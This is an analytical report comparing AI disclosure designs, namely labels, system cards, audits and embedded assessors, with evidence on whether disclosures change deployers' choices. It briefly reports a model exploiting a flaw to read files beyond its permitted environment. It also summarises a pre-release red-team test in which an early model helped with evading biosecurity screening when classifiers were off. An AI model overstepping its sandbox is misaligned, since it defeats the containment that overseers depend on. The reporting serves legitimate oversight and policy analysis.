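Perault argues that long mandates favour large companies, because a start-up without lawyers risks penalties for any mistake and may face different rules in every state. Mandates that require a company to speculate about future harms may also violate the First Amendment. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has blocked parts of two California laws that required online companies to report on risks to children or on content moderation. The complaint about start-ups applies less to the frontier AI laws, which place their heaviest duties on large developers.

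A label would be quick to read, and a firm that needs current tax law could choose a model from the first item alone. But the bank could already find the first five items in a few minutes, and it couldn't learn from them how often the model is wrong. It could learn that from the sixth if legislators chose the benchmark well. Perault would let developers vary the format, but food labels are comparable partly because their format is uniform.

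A fixed benchmark would also become less useful as models improve. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.99 per cent on OpenAI's test of whether users can override a developer's instructions, and Anthropic calls one of its own tests of political manipulation inconclusive partly because it appears saturated. Once every model scores close to 100, the figure on the label is boilerplate, a problem that calorie counts do not have. A regulator would have to replace the benchmark every year or so, and each replacement would prevent comparison with older models.

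Long system cards avoid this because developers add harder tests as models improve and can include unexpected findings. Anthropic reports, for example, that Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw during outside testing to read files beyond its permitted environment. Legislators designing a label would not have thought to require that information. However, the developer decides what to test and what to leave out. Few buyers will read the cards, though specialist reviewers partly make up for this by reading them for everyone else.

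Independent audits and resident assessors reduce the developer's control. Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. OpenAI followed in November, reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Design | What the bank could learn | Who may withhold or redact |
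|---|---|---|
| Short label | A few comparable facts | Nobody, but the label asks for little |
| System card | Detailed results, mostly against the developer's older models | The developer |
| Illinois audit | Whether the developer follows its own safety framework | The developer, which publishes the report with redactions |
| Assessors at Anthropic | METR's independent view of the company's risks | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report |
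| Assessors at OpenAI | Findings within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

The law requires the audit, so a developer cannot cancel it after a bad year. But the developer picks and pays the auditor, and a company can comply fully with a weak framework. Assessors inside a company can see unreleased models and internal records that an annual auditor might miss, but they are there under an agreement that the company can decline to renew. Both arrangements concentrate on severe risks, so neither is likely to answer the bank's question about repayment dates.

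Outside testing can help buyers who never read the testers' reports. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused requests for help with evading screening when the separate biological classifiers were switched off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the change strengthened a second line of defence. SecureBio delivered its final report four days before the release and published its own account 15 days after it, so a buyer who signed on launch day got the improved model before they could read that account.

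## Which disclosed items have changed deployers' choices

SecureBio's tests improved an OpenAI model for buyers who had read nothing about the tests. A disclosed item can also work by leading a deployer to choose a different product, as warning labels on cereal led shoppers to do in Chile. Five kinds of source, listed here from most to least convincing, provide evidence that this happens with AI.

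| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Field intervention: researchers add a disclosure to some products and not to others | Whether the disclosure caused a change | Few products and short periods |
| Observed demand: records of what buyers used and paid | What buyers do with their own money | Products differ in many ways at once |
| Choice experiment: buyers pick between invented products | How much each fact matters compared with others | Nobody has to pay or live with the choice |
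| Purchasing rule: an organisation refuses products that lack a certain answer | That a fact can exclude a product | Rarely shows how many products it excluded |
| Survey | What buyers call important | Answers cost nothing |

Field interventions and demand records show what people do (observed preferences), while choice experiments and surveys show what people say they would do (stated preferences). A purchasing rule binds real buyers, but the officials who write it may never have to turn down a product they want.

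### Model cards added to 42 models

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) ran a field intervention on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. They chose 42 models that were among the 5,000 most downloaded but had no model card, or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee who co-wrote the paper wrote a detailed card for each model. The cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write.

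For comparison, the researchers randomly sampled 92 similar models whose cards were also missing or sparse, and left those alone. They measured average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after the new cards appeared. Some models have many times more downloads than others, so they expressed each model's figures relative to its own earlier average. The estimated effect is a difference between two changes:

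effect = change among models with new cards − change among comparison models

The subtraction removes growth that affected the whole site. The researchers added the cards in two batches, with very different results.

| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Models that received a card | 26 | 16 |
| Week of upload | 7 November 2022 | 14 November 2022 |
| Change in their downloads (95 per cent interval) | +2.2% (−1.5% to +5.9%) | +29.0% (+10.6% to +47.5%) |
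| Change in the comparison group | +2.4% (+0.5% to +4.4%) | No significant change |

In the second batch, the difference from the comparison group was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.01). In the first batch, the estimated effect was slightly negative, and the intervals make a true effect above about 4 per cent unlikely.

Combining the batches gives an inconclusive result, because the estimate depends on how they are weighted. Downloads of the 42 models rose by about 12 per cent on average if every model counts equally, but by only about 3 per cent if each batch is weighted by its statistical precision. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, because people download fewer models during the holiday. But Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, so it does not explain the difference between the batches well.

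Downloads are also a poor measure of deployments. A student may download a model to try it once, and a program may fetch the same model every time it starts. The intervention added a whole card, with instructions, training details, results and limits, so we cannot tell which item mattered. Some people may have needed only the instructions for running the model.

To find out whether the cards informed users, researchers would have to check whether users moved from worse models to better ones. Even a reliable rise in downloads would not prove this. If honest cards increased downloads of 21 good models by 30 per cent and reduced downloads of 21 bad ones by 30 per cent, the average change would be zero, even though the cards had helped users choose better models. If the cards instead raised downloads of all 42 models by 15 per cent, they would have worked as advertising.

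### Long cards and popular models

A later study of the same website covered far more models but involved no intervention. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, started with the 2.67 million public models on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026. They dropped models that were less than six months old or very small, or that had fewer than two likes, which left 66,909. They compared the top tenth by monthly downloads with the bottom 80 per cent on 31 features.

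The median card was 451 words long for the popular models and 234 for the unpopular ones. Wu and colleagues measured such differences with Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a randomly chosen popular model has a higher value than a randomly chosen unpopular one, minus the probability that it has a lower value. Zero means no difference, and 0.147 is the conventional threshold for a small effect.

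| Feature of the card or its metadata | Cliff's delta, by downloads |
|---|---|
| Length of the card | 0.30 |
| Blocks of code | 0.28 |
| Links to research papers | 0.27 |
| Links to GitHub, a site for sharing code | 0.26 |

These differences are modest. A delta of 0.30 means that the popular model has the longer card in about 65 per cent of pairs. Declaring a licence, datasets or test results made even less difference, and none of these reached the threshold for a small effect.

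Users may still consider licences and test results. Wu and colleagues recorded whether a model declared a licence, but not what the licence allowed. A company would probably avoid a model whose licence forbids commercial use, but the comparison treats that licence the same as a permissive one. It also treats excellent test results the same as terrible ones.

Wu and colleagues did not measure limitations sections separately. They checked 18 popular cards by hand and found text on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them, but they did not check unpopular cards in this way. Liang and colleagues' data from 2022 allow a rough comparison. Of the 100 most downloaded models with cards, 39 had a limitations section, compared with 17 per cent of all models with cards. However, 89 per cent of the limitations sections in the top 100 included disclaimers, such as "not intended for production".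 A developer could say that about almost any free model, so much of this text is probably boilerplate.

Popularity can also lead to better documentation. A well-known company has staff to write long cards, and a developer whose model attracts thousands of users has more reason to explain it. Wu and colleagues report associations and do not claim that a longer card will make a model popular.

### How buyers respond to price

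The best records of how AI buyers spend their money come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through a single connection. Every seller there states its price in dollars per million tokens, which gives buyers the kind of common unit that helped Chilean shoppers. Buyers can also switch models easily, so if a disclosed item changes choices anywhere, it should do so here.

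*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used these records to estimate how demand responds to price. Simply comparing different models would mislead, because better models tend to cost more and also attract more users. The researchers therefore looked at open models, which developers publish for anyone to run. Several companies may offer the same open model at different prices, so a buyer can choose a cheaper provider without giving up model quality.

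The price elasticity estimated from 32,539 daily records was −1.11, with a standard error of 0.22. When one company cuts its price for a model by 10 per cent, its sales of that model rise by about 11 per cent. The estimate controls for speed, delay and maximum input length. Without controls for differences between models and sellers, it was only −0.55.

When customers don't specify a seller, OpenRouter's software chooses one based partly on price. Some of the measured response therefore comes from an algorithm rather than from people comparing prices. This is encouraging for disclosure mandates because software can act on a fact that buyers never look at, as long as the fact comes in a standard form.

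*State of AI* (2026), an analysis of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found a much weaker relationship between price and use. Across different models, a 10 per cent lower price is associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. The two results are compatible because buyers readily switch between sellers of an identical model, but many will pay more for a model they consider better or more reliable.

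### Capability and the limits of published scores

Buyers on OpenRouter care about capability more for some tasks than for others. They have little reason to pay for the best model if a cheap one translates well enough. Demirer and colleagues matched each model with an index that combines its results on eight tests. In late 2025 the best models scored above 0.7, while the models people used averaged 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation.

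Users in the legal category paid an average of $0.16 per million input tokens, compared with $1.40 for search engine optimisation, so what people pay does not simply follow how serious the work is.

New models can win customers quickly. In December 2025 the ten most used models accounted for about 60 per cent of traffic, and none of them had existed in February. Buyers may have been responding to published test results, but they could also have tried a new model on their own work for a few cents to see whether it did better.

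*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study of the same marketplace, describes a case in which buyers favoured a model with a higher price and a lower published test score. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4 per cent on a coding test, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9 per cent. Yet in the weeks after Gemini's release, people used Claude more. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had strengths the test missed, worked better with popular coding tools, or benefited from its brand. The comparison is flawed because Google at first offered Gemini in a free version with strict limits on use.

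Many buyers seem to compare a new model mainly with the one they already use. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of rival models fell little. System cards suit such buyers because the cards mostly compare a model with its developer's earlier ones.

Demirer and colleagues also had data on companies that buy models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. In any month up to June 2025, more than half of these companies used a single model. Most of the others did nearly all their work with one model and seemed only to be experimenting with the rest. These buyers may have compared several models before settling on one, but few could shift work between models whenever a new fact came out. Azure's customers also had limited choice, because OpenAI's were the only widely used models on the service at the time.

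### When a large price gap wins

Closed models are available only from their developers or the developers' partners. In 2025 open models cost about 90 per cent less than closed models with similar index scores, but closed models still accounted for more than half of OpenRouter's traffic throughout the year. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the index may miss real differences in quality, or that buyers may value open models less because of weaker reputations, privacy concerns or poorer customer support.

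*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that closed models from the four leading US developers had fallen to 23 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic by July 2026, although their total use was still growing. The paper argues that switching costs such as accumulated chat histories may slow customers down but do not keep them from leaving when the difference in value for money is large enough.

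OpenRouter's customers are not typical deployers. Many are young technology companies, and programming accounts for about half of recent use. A bank that signs a three-year contract after a security review probably responds more slowly to price and capability, but the marketplace data do not show how much more slowly.

OpenRouter's pages could also show whether buyers care about what happens to their data. They list how long each seller of a model keeps customers' data. Demirer and colleagues collected this information but left it out of their main estimates of demand. In late 2025, fourteen open models had at least ten sellers each. If one seller stopped keeping customers' data while the others changed nothing, researchers could compare its sales before and after with those of its rivals. This would hold the model constant and isolate a single disclosed item, which the Hugging Face intervention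 could not do.

### What radiologists say they would pay for

Choice experiments can separate the effects of facts that always appear together in a real market. *Physicians' preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools* (von Wedel and Hagist, 2022) reports an experiment in which 114 German radiologists each made ten choices between two hypothetical AI tools, with the option of taking neither. The tools differed in vendor type, task, quality of results, time saved and price per scan. Most of the participants were self-employed in their own practices, so they might well buy such tools themselves.

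The researchers used the choices to infer how much radiologists valued each feature. For example, if radiologists choose a higher-quality option as often as a lower-quality one that costs €3 less, the higher quality is worth €3 to them.

| Improvement | Value per scan |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis 50 per cent faster instead of 10 per cent faster | €5.16 |
| Finds anomalies the radiologist would miss, instead of only those the radiologist would find | €3.01 |
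| Bought from a start-up instead of an established software supplier | Not statistically significant |

Speed was worth more than quality to German outpatient practices because they earn more by treating more patients, and the researchers point out that the payment system hardly rewards better care. Disclosing higher accuracy may change few purchases if the buyer doesn't benefit from accuracy.

However, the experiment left out the quality information that would probably have mattered most. An early version included tools whose quality was worse than the radiologist's. The five radiologists who helped design the study avoided these tools regardless of their other features, so the researchers removed that option to keep it from dominating every choice. Five people are too few to prove anything, but their reaction fits the theory that buyers can learn more from an admitted weakness than from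 a claimed strength. Because the option was removed, the final results understate how much quality matters over its full range.

The researchers also told participants the quality of each tool as fact, whereas a real buyer has to believe or check the vendor's claim. The experiment did not vary who had tested the tool, on which patients, or whether it worked equally well for men and women. It can show that radiologists value quality, but not which disclosures would convince them that a tool has it.

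### Telling physicians about training data

In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) tested disclosure more directly by surveying 420 US family doctors and internists between 2023 and early 2024 about MedAssist, a fictional tool that advised on whether to treat or refer a patient. Some physicians, chosen at random, read a five-sentence description. The others read a ten-sentence version that added where the developer had built and trained the tool, what data it had used, and the tool's AUC. AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a random patient with a condition than to a random patient without it.

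The extra facts in the longer description did not affect whether physicians said they would choose to use the tool in their practice. They also made no significant difference to how much physicians thought the tool had improved care. Physicians who read the longer description were 0.14 points more confident in their final decision on a five-point scale, but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes. Physicians who already had experience with AI did not respond differently to the longer description.

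This is the best evidence here on training data because the researchers chose at random which physicians saw the facts. It has the same weakness as the Hugging Face studies, since the researchers varied how much the physicians read but not whether the information was favorable. A stronger test would tell one group that the tool's AUC was 0.95 and another that it was 0.60, or tell one group that the developer had trained the tool on patients like theirs and another that it had not. If both groups reacted the same way, we could conclude that physicians ignore such facts.

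The sample is also a limited guide to purchasing. The researchers invited 10,000 physicians, and fewer than one in 20 took part. Participants imagined a consultation with a patient, whereas hospital committees usually decide which software to buy.

Survey results are more favourable. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025), clinicians most often called safety and performance important in AI, but they also rated transparency fairly highly. They generally preferred more information about a prediction, such as more examples of similar patients. But clinicians may want such information and still make the same decision once they have it. In that case the information has no value in the economic sense, though it may make them more comfortable.

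### Rules that require an answer

An organisation can make a disclosed item matter by refusing to buy without it. Such a rule is stricter if the vendor must give a particular answer than if any answer will do.

The GovAI Coalition, a network of US public agencies that the city of San José started in 2023, publishes the AI FactSheet, a form on which vendors describe a system's purpose, training data, performance and bias, among other things. Requiring the form excludes only vendors that refuse to complete it. A vendor that has never tested for bias can say so and remain eligible, unless the agency decides that the answer is unacceptable. The form does help small agencies ask the same questions as large ones without having to write them.

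In December 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, told agencies that buy language models to obtain documents from the vendor, including an acceptable-use policy and a model, system or data card. All large developers already publish these, so the requirement will seldom decide which of them wins a contract.

An earlier memorandum, from April 2025, told agencies to include terms in their AI contracts that permanently forbid vendors to train commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent. A vendor that insists on using customers' data for training cannot accept such a contract. Because the restriction is a condition of sale, officials do not have to weigh a vendor's training practices against price or capability.

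Government bans on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, show that the location of data can be decisive. DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. The company disclosed in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China. Within weeks, Australia and several US states, including Texas and New York, banned the chatbot from government devices. Italy's data protection authority asked the company what data it collected and where it stored them, found the reply inadequate, and ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The regulator treated an incomplete answer as bad news, unlike many participants in the disclosure experiments.

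We can't attribute the bans to the privacy policy alone. Officials also worried about Chinese state influence and censorship, and they knew where the company was based without reading its policy. Many of the bans covered an app that employees could download for free, so they were not ordinary purchasing decisions.

Outside government, many users seem to have judged DeepSeek's models separately from where they run. DeepSeek publishes its models openly, so companies elsewhere can offer them without sending data to China, as Microsoft did on Azure. Demirer and colleagues found that DeepSeek's models reached 20 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic at their peak in mid-2025, months after the bans. A bank could reject DeepSeek's own service because of where it stores data and still use a DeepSeek model on an American server. The traffic figures do not show how many customers chose their supplier based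 on where it stores data.

### Whether an indemnity can replace the facts

Since 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have offered business customers indemnities, which are promises to defend them against certain copyright claims over the companies' AI products. These usually come with conditions, such as that the customer did not switch off safeguards or set out to copy someone's work. An indemnity can make facts about training data less valuable to a buyer, even if it covers only part of the loss.

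Suppose the bank is choosing between two writing assistants. There is a 20 per cent chance that Assistant A was trained on pirated books, which would cost the bank an average of $100,000 in legal expenses. Assistant B was trained only on licensed books but costs $30,000 more. Without further information, the bank buys A, because its expected legal cost is $20,000. If the bank learned that A's books were pirated, it would buy B and save an average of $70,000. There is a 20 per cent chance of this, so knowing whether the books were pirated is worth an average of $14,000 to the bank.

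| Share of legal costs the developer covers | Bank's remaining cost if the data are pirated | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $14,000 |
| 50% | $50,000 | $4,000 |
| 70% or more | $30,000 or less | $0 |

Once the indemnity covers 70 per cent of the loss, the bank buys A whatever it learns about the books, so it has no reason to ask about them. The indemnity does not make the data any cleaner or leave the novelist whose book the developer copied any better off.

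Buyers may also learn something from an indemnity. Grossman's 1981 paper on disclosure also dealt with warranties, and the reasoning is similar. A promise to pay for defects costs more for a seller with a defective product, so buyers can treat it as a sign of quality. The sign is weaker when every large developer makes much the same promise, as they now do for copyright. The bank therefore learns little from copyright indemnities when choosing between OpenAI and Google, but it might learn something if a small vendor refused to offer one.

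Facts about training data still have some value where the indemnity doesn't protect the buyer. The indemnity may not compensate the bank if a court orders the developer to withdraw the model, and it is worth little if the developer goes bankrupt. A company that runs a free open model on its own computers may have no indemnity. Indemnities could be one reason some companies pay far more for closed models, but the demand studies did not measure their effect.

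### The evidence for each item

In the table, confidence means how sure we can be that an item changes what deployers choose, not how important the item is. Several rows rely on findings about hospitals, hiring software and safety tests from earlier sections, because the demand studies and experiments above did not isolate the items in those rows.

| Disclosed item | Best evidence | Observed or stated? | Direction | Confidence |
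|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Sales of identical open models on OpenRouter | Observed | A 10% lower price brings about 11% more use | High for software developers, moderate for large organisations |
| Capability | Rapid switching to new models on OpenRouter; radiologists' choices | Both | Towards better models when the task needs them | High for capability itself, low for published scores |
| Data retention and location | Federal contract terms; bans on DeepSeek's chatbot | Observed, as rules | Against storage in China and training on customers' data | High for public bodies with such rules, low for other buyers |
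| Licence | Downloads of 66,909 models | Observed | Declaring a licence makes little difference; the effect of its terms is unmeasured | Low |
| Copyright indemnity | Economic reasoning only | Neither | Should reduce interest in training data | Low |
| Performance on the buyer's own population | 61% of US hospitals with predictive models had tested accuracy on their own patients | Observed testing, reported by hospitals | Effect on purchases unmeasured | Low |
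| Bias results | New York employers that paid for audits and did not post them | Observed, through auditors' accounts | Employers hide bad results; effect on their choice of software unmeasured | Low |
| Training-data sources | Randomised survey of 420 physicians | Stated | No significant effect from a longer description | Moderate that a brief description changes little, low for specific good or bad news |
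| Red-team results (attempts to make a model misbehave) | SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra | Observed, but only in the developer | The developer improved the model; effect on buyers unmeasured | Low |
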